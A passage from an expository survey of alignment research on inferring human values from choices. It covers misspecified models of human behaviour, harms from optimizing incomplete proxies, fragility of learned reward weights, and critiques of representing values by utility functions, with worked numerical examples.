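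Their model fitted better than Bradley–Terry on all four sets of human choices they tried, about hotels, voting districts, cars and rental homes. For districts and cars, a purely statistical model whose weights depend on the available options fitted even better. A better fit supports the model as a description of choices, but it cannot confirm the division into values and errors, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem other divisions would fit just as well. The interviews and corrections described earlier could provide independent evidence about that division, if we assume people are usually honest and right about what they want.

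### How far a slightly wrong model of choice can distort values

No model of human choice is exactly right, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any data on actions that vary continuously, the true model of the person can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and the inferred reward can still have a very large error.

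In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and one unknown parameter determines whether they value low or high numbers. The person picks 1, so an analyst who assumes noisy rationality infers that they value high numbers. But a person who values low numbers might greatly overrate numbers in a tiny interval around 1. In that case the analyst infers the opposite of the truth, even if the interval is so small that the error hardly changes the overall pattern of choices. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the error has to fall exactly on the choices in the data.

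They also prove a reassuring result for models that meet a condition called strong log-concavity:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed models

Divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the bound. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to rise to a single peak and then fall as a reward parameter increases, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an action starts becoming less likely, it must not become more likely again as the parameter keeps rising. Even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. In an example from Hong and colleagues, going up is best if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

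They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best. This assumption fails when better pay and longer holidays always come together, as in the earlier job example.

In simulations, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the assumed model of human behavior was small. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and tried to infer the landing pad's position from how they flew. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The estimated position improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to how people flew. This is encouraging, but the analyst already knew that the players wanted to reach a pad and had only one number to infer.

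Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error by how far apart two reward functions' values are, because functions with similar values can rank options in opposite orders. For example, a reward function that gives 0.01 to salad and 0 to cake is close to one that gives 0 to salad and 0.01 to cake, but they rank the two foods in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order.

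By this measure, noisy rationality is a safe assumption only when the person behaves exactly as a noisily rational person with slightly different values would. Other departures can be harmful, however small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a utility difference of 0.02 in favour of salad picks it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point in the model is enough to confuse the two. This hardly matters if both people are nearly indifferent, but people can also be inconsistent about choices that matter a great deal, as they were with the divisive pairs of kidney patients.

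Misjudging how consistent people are is harmless by itself. Doubling the assumed noise doubles every inferred utility and leaves the ranking unchanged, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, proves a general version of this. Misjudging how much people discount the future, however, can do harm. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 9,000 for entering a room and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty counts as 9,000, cancelling the reward. At 0.91, it counts as 9,100, leaving a net loss of 100 that could outweigh everything else the person cares about. An analyst who assumes 0.9 cannot tell from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes such rewards and penalties. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to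 a distance of at least 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of errors about what the person's actions lead to.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, show that the effect of a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the error. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity and a unique best fit, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. But the bound can be too loose to help. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of 4.4, so the assumed model could give a probability of about 1% to an action the person always takes and still satisfy the bound.

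Skalse and Abate suggest that considering a smaller set of reward functions might avoid some of these failures. Nobody has reason to believe that a person gains 9,000 by entering a room and loses 10,000 by leaving it. A model with a few named attributes would exclude such rewards, so restricting the model can make inferred values more reliable as well as easier to read. But the smaller set still has to contain the person's actual values.

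### Leaving out something that matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an AI system maximizes a proxy, a utility function that includes only some of the attributes a person values. In their model, the person's utility rises with every attribute, but improving any attribute uses up limited resources.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so total utility is the sum of their levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being. The table uses a made-up starting point and assumes no level can fall below zero.

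| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the proxy can help at first, since revenue and quality start out low. After that, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy.

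They also prove when this is certain to eventually push total utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough, it happens exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Even an additive utility function meets this condition if each further unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit relative to the resources it uses, so the harm doesn't require any interaction between attributes.

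Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition doesn't identify the cases that matter. Suppose someone cares equally about happiness and beauty, which cannot fall below zero and must satisfy

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

A system that pursues only happiness ends with about 4.25 happiness and 0 beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each (a total of 6) but better than starting with 2 of each (a total of 4). The condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't predict whether people end up worse off than they started. It also excludes any utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can do harm under those too.

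Neth's alternative condition is that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. Someone who starts with 3 of each meets this condition, but someone who starts with 2 of each does not. The condition almost immediately implies that pursuing the proxy to the end is worse than doing nothing. The proof doesn't show how soon things get worse, and a system that stops early may do only good.

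Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the system keeps the omitted attributes constant, or if people revise the proxy often enough. The best version combines both remedies. At each step, the system trades off only two attributes, the one whose improvement would do the most good for the resources it uses and the one whose improvement would do the least. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, which is what people use proxies to avoid. A less demanding policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This may never find the best outcome, but people only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse.

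### The right attributes with the wrong trade-offs

A model that includes every attribute a person cares about can still lead to an outcome they hate if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that increase with each of these attributes. If the person would hate even one of the states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse, some proxy of this kind leads to that state. For example, a restaurant's AI system whose proxy increases with both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

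The loss from optimizing a mistaken proxy depends on the size of the mistake. In Neth's example, the best result for someone who values happiness and beauty equally is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts beauty at half its proper weight gives 3.74 for happiness and 2.74 for beauty. The total is then 6.47, a loss of less than 3%. Beauty falls to zero only if the proxy gives it less than about a nineteenth of its proper weight.

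High accuracy on held-out choices does little to rule out a rare but serious error. In another of Cross and colleagues' examples, two trains approach a junction where each can go straight or turn, and they collide if both turn.

| | Both straight | Only train 2 turns | Only train 1 turns | Both turn and crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to people | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Faulty model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

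The faulty model is correct for three of the four settings, but a system that picks the setting with the highest score will cause the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and a model could be correct for all but one of them and still lead the system to choose the worst.

A simpler model would avoid this error. An additive model fitted to the three safe settings would predict 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.2 for the crash, which is too high but still the lowest of the four predictions. Unlike an additive model, a flexible model can represent an isolated peak, so it may need more testing before a system acts on it, even if it predicts better on average. Simplicity protects only against errors of this kind. Leaving out an attribute to keep a model simple would bring back the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

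Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how probable each proxy is. They consider a prior that favours simple functions, but the answer would again depend on the programming language. They also suggest designs that optimise less intensely, such as quantilizers, which choose among the better actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the railway example with ten switches, a system that picked at random from the top 10% of settings would choose the crash about one time in a hundred instead of every time.

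### Values that may not fit a utility function

All these proofs represent values by a reward or utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions that starting point. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and which aims to make AI systems do this on people's behalf.

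One of their objections is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. Suppose someone cannot decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician. If the two careers had equal utility for them, an extra $100 a year for nurses would make nursing the better choice. Many people would still be undecided, which means that they consider neither career better but don't consider the two equal either. A single utility function cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

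A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. Suppose nursing scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 for self-expression, and music scores the reverse. With weights of 0.7 on usefulness and 0.3 on self-expression, nursing wins by 0.72 to 0.48. With the weights swapped, music wins by the same margin. If the person accepts both sets of weights and prefers an option only when both agree, they prefer neither career. They would still have no preference if nursing's usefulness rose to 0.95. Gilbert and colleagues' cautious method works similarly, but its set of utility functions represents what the analyst doesn't know, whereas the person in this example has no further preference to discover.

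The warnings about proxies also hold without a single utility function. Neth notes that his condition for harm requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, which can leave some pairs unranked. Someone who rejects numerical utilities can still accept that a system will do harm by driving something important to its minimum.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences leave out much of what values mean. Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, but a record that someone avoided the act doesn't show whether they found it cruel, dull or expensive. Adding more utility functions doesn't answer this objection. An analyst could include cruelty as an attribute, but would need to know what the person counts as cruel, which choices alone may not reveal.

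The reason behind a preference can also determine whether a system should act on it. Someone might ignore the number of a kidney patient's dependents out of conviction or, as in the earlier example, only to save effort. The same utility function fits their choices in both cases.
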